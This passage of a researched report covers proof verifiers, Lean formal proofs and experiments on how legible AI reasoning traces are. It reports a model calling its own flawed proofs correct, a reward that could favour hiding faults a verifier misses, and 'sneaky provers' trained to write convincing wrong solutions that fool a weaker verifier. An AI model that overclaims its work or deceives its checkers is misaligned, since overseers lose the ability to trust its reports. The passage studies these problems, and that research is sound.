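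The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verdicts stayed the same. The second verifier produced these quality scores, and the first was trained to get high scores from it, so some of the gain may come from fitting the second verifier's scoring rather than from better reports.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. When Shao and colleagues asked this model to grade its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They changed the task so that each reply contains a proof and an assessment of that proof, and set the reward for a correctly formatted reply to

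*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the quality of the model's list of faults. If *m* is 1 for an accurate assessment and 0 for a misleading one, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Quality of its assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
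| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A model that can't solve a problem does better when its reply acknowledges the failure than when it claims success. It does better still when it finds and fixes the error before replying, which is the behavior the researchers wanted.

This scheme counts a model as honest when its self-assessment agrees with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fault and gives the proof 1, a model that doesn't report the fault earns 1.00, while one that reports it and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88. The reward is only as good as the verifier, so the verifier has to improve as the proofs do.

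### Labelling new proofs without people

As the model's proofs got better, their errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three stages:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the second verifier checks that report several times, and the report stands if most of the checks confirm it.
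3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no report of a fault stands, it gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This works because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. Repeating the analysis also helps with faults that the verifier detects only some of the time. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of catching a fault, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. With a 1% chance per analysis, that figure rises to 53%. More analyses make no difference if the verifier can never detect the fault.

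In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

### Which results experts graded

DeepSeek tested the finished model on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, and other problem sets. Experts graded some of the proofs, and the model's own verifier graded the rest:

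| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other (118 of 120 points) | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of DeepMind's olympiad model on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts chosen by DeepSeek |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs | Its own verifier |
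| DeepSeek's own set, 91 problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |

The olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam paper was 90. The last two rows are much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's model was trained to score well with the verifier that graded it, and the other models were not.

The competition results also took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 of its checks, for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of the 20 fully solved problems all passed, and on the others the model usually found real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier works on problems of this kind, though 24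 problems is a small sample. The CMO and Putnam problems were also about a year old when DeepSeek released the model, so it may have seen solutions to them.

IMO-ProofBench comes from DeepMind, whose experts graded the other models. DeepSeek's experts followed the same guidelines, but some of the difference between the two companies' models could still come from the graders. DeepMind also built an automatic grader for the benchmark. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that its average scores for 14 public models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal models, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. Errors on single proofs can cancel out in these averages, and the paper recommends keeping human graders to check individual grades.

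DeepSeek later lost its lead over other methods. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that a pipeline built from off-the-shelf models did better on the advanced problems than one that used DeepSeekMath-V2. Expert graders placed the off-the-shelf pipeline second, behind DeepMind's unreleased Aletheia.

Research mathematics is harder to grade, even for people. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians independently graded answers to 18 research-level questions. They sometimes disagreed because the second grader didn't know that a result the model had cited existed and applied, and so marked the answer wrong. DeepSeek avoids this problem by requiring a proof of every result that a model cites from a paper. That suits a competition, but a research article written under the same rule could be thousands of pages long.

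### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, which most recent large projects use, an author writes a statement and its proof as code. Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results it has already accepted, so fluent wording does not affect the outcome. For example, it would accept a proof of 3 × 12 − 6 = 30 that takes 3 × 12 to be 36, but reject one that takes it to be 38.

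But Lean would also accept a proof that 3 × 12 + 6 = 42. If a model misread "gives 6 pens away" as "buys 6 more" when it wrote the formal statement, every step of the proof would pass, but the answer to the shopkeeper's problem would be wrong. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended.

A careless or dishonest author can also leave holes in a proof. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" for steps the author hasn't proved, and it lets authors add their own axioms. A simple command exposes both by listing everything a proof assumes. Lean's reference manual recommends a stricter check for proofs that might be deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly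 this statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel.

After that check, a reader still has to trust the kernel, the tool and the person who wrote the statement. Kernels can have errors too, and in July Lean (2026) fixed one that let a deliberately deceptive program get false statements accepted.

### Whether the statement is the right one

A mistake in a formal statement can be tiny. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A straightforward two-line version in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

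People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition is accidentally written so that no object satisfies it, any claim about "every" such object is true, and a model can prove it in one line.

Checking the statement can take a lot of reading. The formal classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest ones carefully. He writes that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. A list that left out a real group would have made the theorem false and blocked the proof, but the proof might still have succeeded if a definition had been slightly too broad.

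Sometimes the formal code proves less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, some with Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code didn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Because of a sign error, authors have since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code. A kernel would catch that kind of error. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, carries a similar warning that Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

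### The large proofs of 2026

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. People suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

The Claude agents divided the work into about 30,000 smaller theorems and usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how one agent approved a false statement based on an argument, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case. Such mistakes could waste time but could not make the final theorem wrong, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement.

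The agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the theorems it depended on. Anthropic therefore recompiled everything and then built the whole proof as a single project. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed the statement, and a second kernel written by other people also accepted the proof.

Mathematicians already trusted Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The version he presented in 1993 had a serious gap that took him a year to repair, but the proof he published in 1995 has stood since. Buzzard put the odds that it was right at 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he wrote that the formal version follows the early literature and "adds nothing". The speed of the formalization impressed him, and it suggests that mathematicians could soon check new research as it appears.

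The classification of finite simple groups was a better test of the published record. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people, too much for most mathematicians to check. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the start-up Axiom Math, reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that put the theorem's proof into Lean in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines.

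Most of the errors the project exposed were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But in 34 places, about one for every 440 pages, the formal proof had to depart from the published argument in a way that Axiom considered noteworthy. The most serious case involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim on which the 1986 proof depends. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem in a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

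Professional mathematicians also produce flawed arguments for correct results, and other experts build on those arguments. The agents found the false claim in the 1986 proof because they could not skip the step in Lean.

### Proofs that nobody can read

A proof can pass every check and still be useless to someone who wants to know why the theorem is true. When asked to assess the Fermat proof, Claude called it "not readable as mathematics". The published files have no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements repeat a statement from another file word for word. Several famous results appear only in the narrow form that the proof needed. Most readers can't even run the check themselves. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and a clean build takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine.

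In the terms used for traces, this proof is sound but barely legible, and the check doesn't reward legibility. Lean's public test of AI provers, for instance, accepts any correct solution and doesn't try to measure whether the code is readable or reusable. Graders of ordinary written proofs can also ignore legibility. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduces a grader that assesses only correctness, and leaves clarity to later work.

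The usual solution is to publish both a formal proof and a readable one. Anthropic released a written walk-through with its code, and says that formal proofs should not replace explanations for people. Axiom has published journal papers that include both kinds of proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Someone still has to compare the two versions, because Lean checks only the formal one.

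Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a closer link between formal results and human-written text. The Stacks Project is a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, in which every result has a permanent tag. Axiom's 16-million-line version attaches these tags to the Lean code, so a reader can go from a formal result to the original text. Axiom built it as a library for other proofs to use, whereas the Fermat files serve a single theorem.

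In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They write that formalising mathematics badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### Beyond mathematics

DeepSeek trained and tested its verifiers only on mathematics. A second verifier that checks whether the reported faults are real could also be used on legal arguments or medical explanations. Experts would first have to agree on what counts as a fault, though, and a disputed reading of a contract is harder to settle than a gap in an olympiad proof.

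Formal checking has also spread, mainly to subjects that already state their claims mathematically, such as economic theory. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Axiom's system found that a well-known 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann relies on an assumption he stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, called his colleagues about it, and they were not alarmed, so "broken" is a strong word for what sounds like a missing step. Lean's own record of 2026 also includes a library of formal economics and a tool for analysing cryptographic protocols, the rules computers use to exchange secrets.

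Outside mathematics, computer proof checking is used most for software, because a program is already a formal object. Lean (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. An earlier automatic tool by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but proofs about whole programs were too brittle, because a small edit to the code could break them.

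In all these fields, the formal proof starts from assumptions that Lean can't test. A proof in economics shows what follows if people behave as the model assumes, and a proof about a program shows that it meets a written specification, which may omit something its users need. In the pen example, Lean can confirm that 3 × 12 − 6 is 30, but someone has to check that each box holds 12 pens.

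## Measuring whether people can follow and check a trace

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is sound, but hardly anyone can read it. Conversely, some traces are easy to read but persuade people to accept a mistake. Measures of soundness miss both problems, so researchers measure legibility separately. They count features of the text, test whether a weaker model can use the trace, or test whether people can find errors in it.

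### Features of the text

The simplest measures need only the text itself. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used three:

- Length, in tokens
- Repetition, the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one. A program converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, then counts it as a repeat if its similarity to an earlier sentence is above 0.85, where identical sentences score 1.
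- Backtracking, the number of steps that revise or abandon an earlier approach, as counted by Gemini 2.5 Flash

In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in traces said that long ones were overwhelming, and that self-corrections and changes of direction made it hard to connect conclusions with premises. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati had 100 people rate four kinds of trace, with 25 people rating each kind. Raw DeepSeek-R1 traces scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well readers understood them, while short summaries of the same traces scored 4.55. However, the raw traces were the best training material for three of the four small models tested.

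These counts cannot detect missing reasoning. "The answer is 30" is short and contains no repetition or backtracking, but it gives the reader nothing to check. The counts can also penalise useful text. "3 × 12 = 38. Wait, that's 36. 36 − 6 = 30" is longer than "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30" and contains a revision, but it is more useful to the reader.

Emmons and colleagues use a second 0–4 scale, called coverage, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro rates whether a trace contains all the reasoning a user would need to arrive at the model's output. In tests, removing paragraphs lowered the coverage score, and encoding the text lowered the legibility score. But on hard questions that five models had answered correctly, every model scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. Developers can therefore use the scales to detect traces turning into gibberish, but the scales are little help in telling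 which of two ordinary traces is easier to check. A strong judge model may also follow a leap in reasoning that a human reader could not.

### Giving part of a trace to a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues mainly measure *transfer utility*. They give a weak model the beginning of a trace and have it finish the problem. If the steps are well explained, the weak model should start to succeed after seeing only a short part of the trace. Sufficiency of Reasoning also uses a second model, but gives it the whole trace without the answer.

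The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models answering questions from MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They took the traces with correct answers, cut each one after every third sentence, and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from each cut.

Suppose the weak models answer correctly in a share *μ*(*x*) of cases after reading the first *x*% of a trace. With *n* evenly spaced values of *x*, the first score is the average:

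first-order transfer utility = (1/*n*) Σₓ *μ*(*x*)

The second score measures how evenly the weak models' first successes are spread along the trace. If a share *h*(*x*) of them come at point *x*, it is

second-order transfer utility = −Σₓ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) ÷ log *n*

Three invented cases with four cutting points show why both scores are useful. The middle columns give the weak model's success rate, assuming that it never loses an answer once it has found it:

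| Trace | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | Whole | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the solution gradually | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Saves everything for the last line | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Gives the answer in the first line | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first-order score alone would rank the third trace highest, although the weak model may only have copied its answer. To see how much copying mattered, Roytburg and colleagues also calculated first-order scores using only the cuts made before the answer appeared. Here are six of the 12 models on MATH:

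| Model | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Repeated sentences | First-order score | Score before the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 4.7% | 34.7% | 29.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 27.0% | 60.0% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 15.5% | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 593 | 11.3% | 39.1% | 37.4% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 13.2% | 57.7% | 58.0% |
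| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 9.5% | 52.8% | 55.4% |

When early answers no longer count, Kimi-K2 drops from first place to sixth of the 12 models, and from second to ninth on the science questions. OpenReasoning-32B comes first on all three tests by this stricter count.

Traces that score poorly on text measures often score well on transfer utility. The first-order transfer utility score correlated with length (0.68), so the long traces that tire people tend to help weak models. When the researchers removed the effect of length, the new ranking of models still resembled the old one on the LSAT (a correlation of 0.80), but much less on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44).

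### Are more accurate models harder to follow?

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility, and conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are of little use for teaching weaker ones. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern because it is the most accurate model and the second worst for transfer. But Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy, rank first and third for transfer.

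The −0.39 correlation also combines results from three tests. The strong models were less accurate on GPQA than on MATH, while the weak models did better with partial traces on GPQA, perhaps because it is multiple choice and they could guess. Such differences between tests can produce a negative correlation even if accuracy and legibility are unrelated among the models. Within each test, the correlations from the paper's figures are only about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13 for GPQA and −0.06 for the LSAT. With 12 models, none of these is clearly different from zero. The study shows that a very accurate model can write traces that are hard for weak models to use, but not that more accurate models generally write less legible traces.

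A further experiment tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can check a trace. On mathematics problems that most of the models had failed, Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's, which fits their transfer scores. A clear trace can't supply knowledge the checker lacks, however, and on the science questions Phi-3-Mini did little better than guessing. The link with transfer utility on those questions disappeared after the researchers accounted for length.

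In this experiment, the researchers counted a trace as wrong only if its final answer was wrong. The results are therefore little evidence about catching traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, such as the one with "3 × 12 = 38". The researchers also didn't test human readers, and they acknowledge that legibility for people may differ.

Developers are unlikely to get high transfer utility just by using their existing reward models. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models answered correctly, scores from two ordinary reward models and one that scores individual steps had almost no correlation with first-order transfer utility.

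### Six formats and 50 students

The most direct test is to give people a mixture of flawed and correct traces, then measure whether they catch the errors and how often they reject correct traces. A time limit helps show how much the writing helps readers, because a patient expert can check even a badly written trace. In one experiment on solutions written to be checkable, people had 45 seconds. A limit that short may also penalise careful readers.

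Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting reasoning, all written by GPT-5. They recorded how long readers took, but their main results concern readers' accuracy. The readers were 50 students from courses at one university. The 27 problems came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and HotPotQA (whose questions require several facts). GPT-5 had reached the right answer to each problem in every format, so differences in its accuracy could not affect the comparison.

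For the error test, each student read one problem in all six formats. Some of the traces contained a single planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. At the end of the study, the students chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs:

| Format | Votes for most helpful | False alarms on correct traces | Errors noticed | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
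| Direct answer, with no request for reasoning | 3 | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 11 | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Several traces with a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 |
| A plan, then the solution (Plan-and-Solve) | 13 | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| A series of smaller questions (Least-to-Most) | 11 | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 |
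| A general template applied to the problem (Buffer of Thoughts) | 7 | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 |

The remaining five students saw no difference between the formats. An error counted as noticed if the student picked any step or answered "I cannot determine".

Students noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format, so this part of the test hardly distinguishes between the formats. The rates may be so high because a student who saw six versions of one problem could compare them, while someone checking a real trace usually has only one.

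Least-to-Most traces led to five false alarms and plain traces to two. Lim and colleagues stress that the false-alarm rate was 2.7 times as high for Least-to-Most, but a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the formats were equally good. The evidence on finding the faulty step is stronger. Students found it in 21 of 24 plain traces but only 12 of 24 Plan-and-Solve traces, a gap that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. This result is still tentative, because it is one of many possible comparisons and the paper reports no significance tests for them.

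The materials also limit the comparison. On the HotPotQA problems, only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts traces contained planted errors, so these two formats were tested on a different mix of problems from the others. GPT-5 also received a different instruction for each format, so the traces differed in wording and level of detail as well as layout. A sample of 50 can reveal a large difference between formats for students like these on short problems, but it can't rank all six formats or show how professionals would cope with a long proof.

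### What readers like and what helps them

In the study, the mismatch between what students preferred and how well they performed was clearest for Plan-and-Solve. It received the most votes overall, and the most for giving students confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, but students located only half of its errors. A plan may make a solution look well organised without making its calculations easier to check.

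But the students' preferences sometimes matched their performance. They voted the plain trace best for detecting wrong steps and Least-to-Most best for finding where the reasoning went wrong, and they identified the faulty step most often in these two formats. The plain trace was also only two votes behind Plan-and-Solve overall, so the study is only weak evidence that people generally prefer formats that help them less.

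A larger study found that preference and performance mostly agreed. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, randomly assigned 125 undergraduates at two American universities to one of four displays. Each student checked ten solutions to GSM8K problems without a time limit. One display was plain text. The others had coloured variables, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps:

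| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students who used the diagram were also the most satisfied, and those who used plain text were the least. The differences in time could be due to chance, but students who used any of the three interactive displays did significantly better at both checking tasks than those who used plain text.

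In this study, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. A display that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores. Each student saw just one correct solution, so the study gives little information about how often students rejected correct solutions.

Another difference is that Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning appeared on the screen, while Lim and colleagues had the model write a different trace for each format. Readers may benefit from help navigating a trace, but not from extra planning text they also have to read. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

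Readers' trust is an even less reliable guide when a trace leaves something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers a model's moral judgment of a scene, with its reasoning. Each person saw one example:

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
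| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About 60% of readers failed to notice an omission, and omissions lowered trust much less than the other errors did. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they trusted the system. Asking readers how much they trust a trace would therefore not reveal this effect.

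Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with a verdict and trusted the system reported fewer errors. This doesn't show that agreement makes readers careless, since a reader who spots an error has good reason to trust the system less. Moral judgments are harder to check than arithmetic, so the detection rates may not carry over to mathematical traces.

A reader who understands every sentence in a trace may still misjudge how the model used those sentences. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people with university degrees traces from easy GSM8K problems and asked which of four marked sentences, if removed, would change a later sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

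Some of the right choices would surprise anyone looking for a logical connection. In one example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that gave the numbers. Removing such a remark may change what the model writes next without affecting the calculation. The low score is therefore good evidence that people can't tell from the text which sentences influenced the model, but it doesn't show that they would miss a false step such as "3 × 12 = 38".

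## What readable traces cost in accuracy

A model trained to write solutions that readers can follow may solve fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. Later work on this loss of accuracy, called the *legibility tax*, builds on an OpenAI experiment reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family on school-level word problems. One model was rewarded only for correct answers, while another also had to convince a much weaker model that its solutions were correct.

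### Training for the answer alone

The outcome reward made the first model very accurate. But the model began to solve each problem in several ways within one reply, so its solutions grew longer. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave solutions to 75 paid contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The mix was balanced between right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score about 50%. The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. They were slower and made more mistakes on solutions from the trained model. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch errors.

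The researchers classed a solution as right or wrong by its final answer, so a contractor who rejected "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30" would apparently have counted as mistaken, because 30 is correct. The test measures how well people spot solutions with wrong answers, but not how well they spot flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

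Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between two language models. The *verifier*, a small model, scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The *prover*, a much larger model, should write solutions that the verifier accepts. These should be correct when it plays the helpful prover and wrong when it plays the sneaky prover. On the pens problem, a sneaky prover might write that the shop gives away 6 pens from each box and that "36 − 18 = 18".

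The game runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles on a separate set of problems, and its reward depends on the verifier's scores.
3. Both models return to their original weights. The next round begins with the prover's new solutions added to the verifier's training data.

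The sneaky solutions show the verifier which mistakes fool it. The helpful prover then has to convince a verifier that is harder to fool.

The aim is a prover and a verifier with two properties. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score for solution *z* to problem *x*, from 0 to 1:

- *Completeness*: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is right and the verifier gives it 1.
- *Soundness*: for every problem, the verifier gives 0 to any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

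"Soundness" here describes the verifier, not the steps of a trace. A verifier could have both properties and still accept the trace with 38, because that trace ends in the right answer.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. In this version, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. If some wrong solution could score above 0, the sneaky prover would earn more by switching to it, so the outcome would not be stable. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution, which no real model can, and it does not guarantee that training will find the stable outcome.

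### How the reward trades accuracy for clarity

In practice, the researchers compared each solution with others to the same problem. If *V′* is the verifier's score minus the average score of the batch, the reward is

*R* = *V′* if *V′* > 0 and the answer suits the prover's role
*R* = −*V′* if *V′* > 0 and the answer does not suit the role
*R* = −1 if *V′* ≤ 0

Suppose that the same four solutions to the pens problem came up in each role:

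| Solution | *V′* | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but hard to follow | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct solution that is hard to follow than for a wrong one that is mildly convincing. This violates the theorem's requirement that every solution suited to the prover's role earn more than every solution that isn't.

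Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that met this requirement, with a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't suit the prover's role, but training went worse. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A very small model could distinguish their solutions throughout this training, whereas under the first reward it no longer could by the last round.

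The game also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. For example, when asked for the age of a girl's father, one prover repeatedly offered to "define some useful concepts" and then answered in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

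### Sixty per cent instead of eighty

Over the training rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions more quickly and reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often. But the model trained only for correct answers was even more accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives its accuracy as 80%, compared with 60% for the helpful prover.

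This gap of 20 percentage points may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible. The reward sometimes penalized right answers more than wrong ones. The two provers were also a single model with different instructions, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because the model was learning to give wrong answers in its other role. The gap also depends on when training stopped. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the answers-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

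They also acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. A person who had to write the final version of a solution while still working it out would probably make more mistakes too.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. They became subtler over the rounds. An early one, about a lemonade stand, speculated about the seller's motives. A later one, about the cost of paint, was orderly and plausible but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its total included four cans instead of three. Contractors judged later sneaky solutions less accurately, but only in a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected the result.

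### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee split the work between two models. They train a *solver* on an outcome reward alone, then freeze its weights. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. A sneaky translator receives the right answer so that it can avoid that answer and write convincing arguments for wrong ones.

The ordinary translator gets −2 if its final answer differs from the solver's, and −2 if the verifier finds its text no more convincing than the average of several attempts. Otherwise, let *v′* be the amount by which it beats the average, in standard deviations. The reward is then

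*R* = *v′* if the solver's answer is right, and −*v′* if it is wrong

A translation with *v′* = 1.2 gets a reward of 1.2 when the solver was right and −1.2 when it was wrong. This discourages very persuasive arguments for wrong answers. But a translation that makes the solver's mistake obvious would probably score below average and get −2, so the reward doesn't encourage the translator to expose mistakes.

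Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They tested the models on 1,024 school-level problems:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince together | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and lost only about one right answer in the whole test. The design nearly guarantees this, since a system that copies an answer is as accurate as its source. There is less evidence that the translations are easy to check, and none of it comes from tests with people. Kim and Lee saw the translations become shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

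The 22.3% also makes joint training look worse than it did at OpenAI, where it lost a quarter of the accuracy of answers-only training. Here it lost about three fifths. Kim and Lee suggest that another main cause of the loss may be that their joint model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The models were small and old by 2026 standards, and a current reasoning model, which writes a trace before its reply, might lose much less.

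### What a rewritten explanation leaves out

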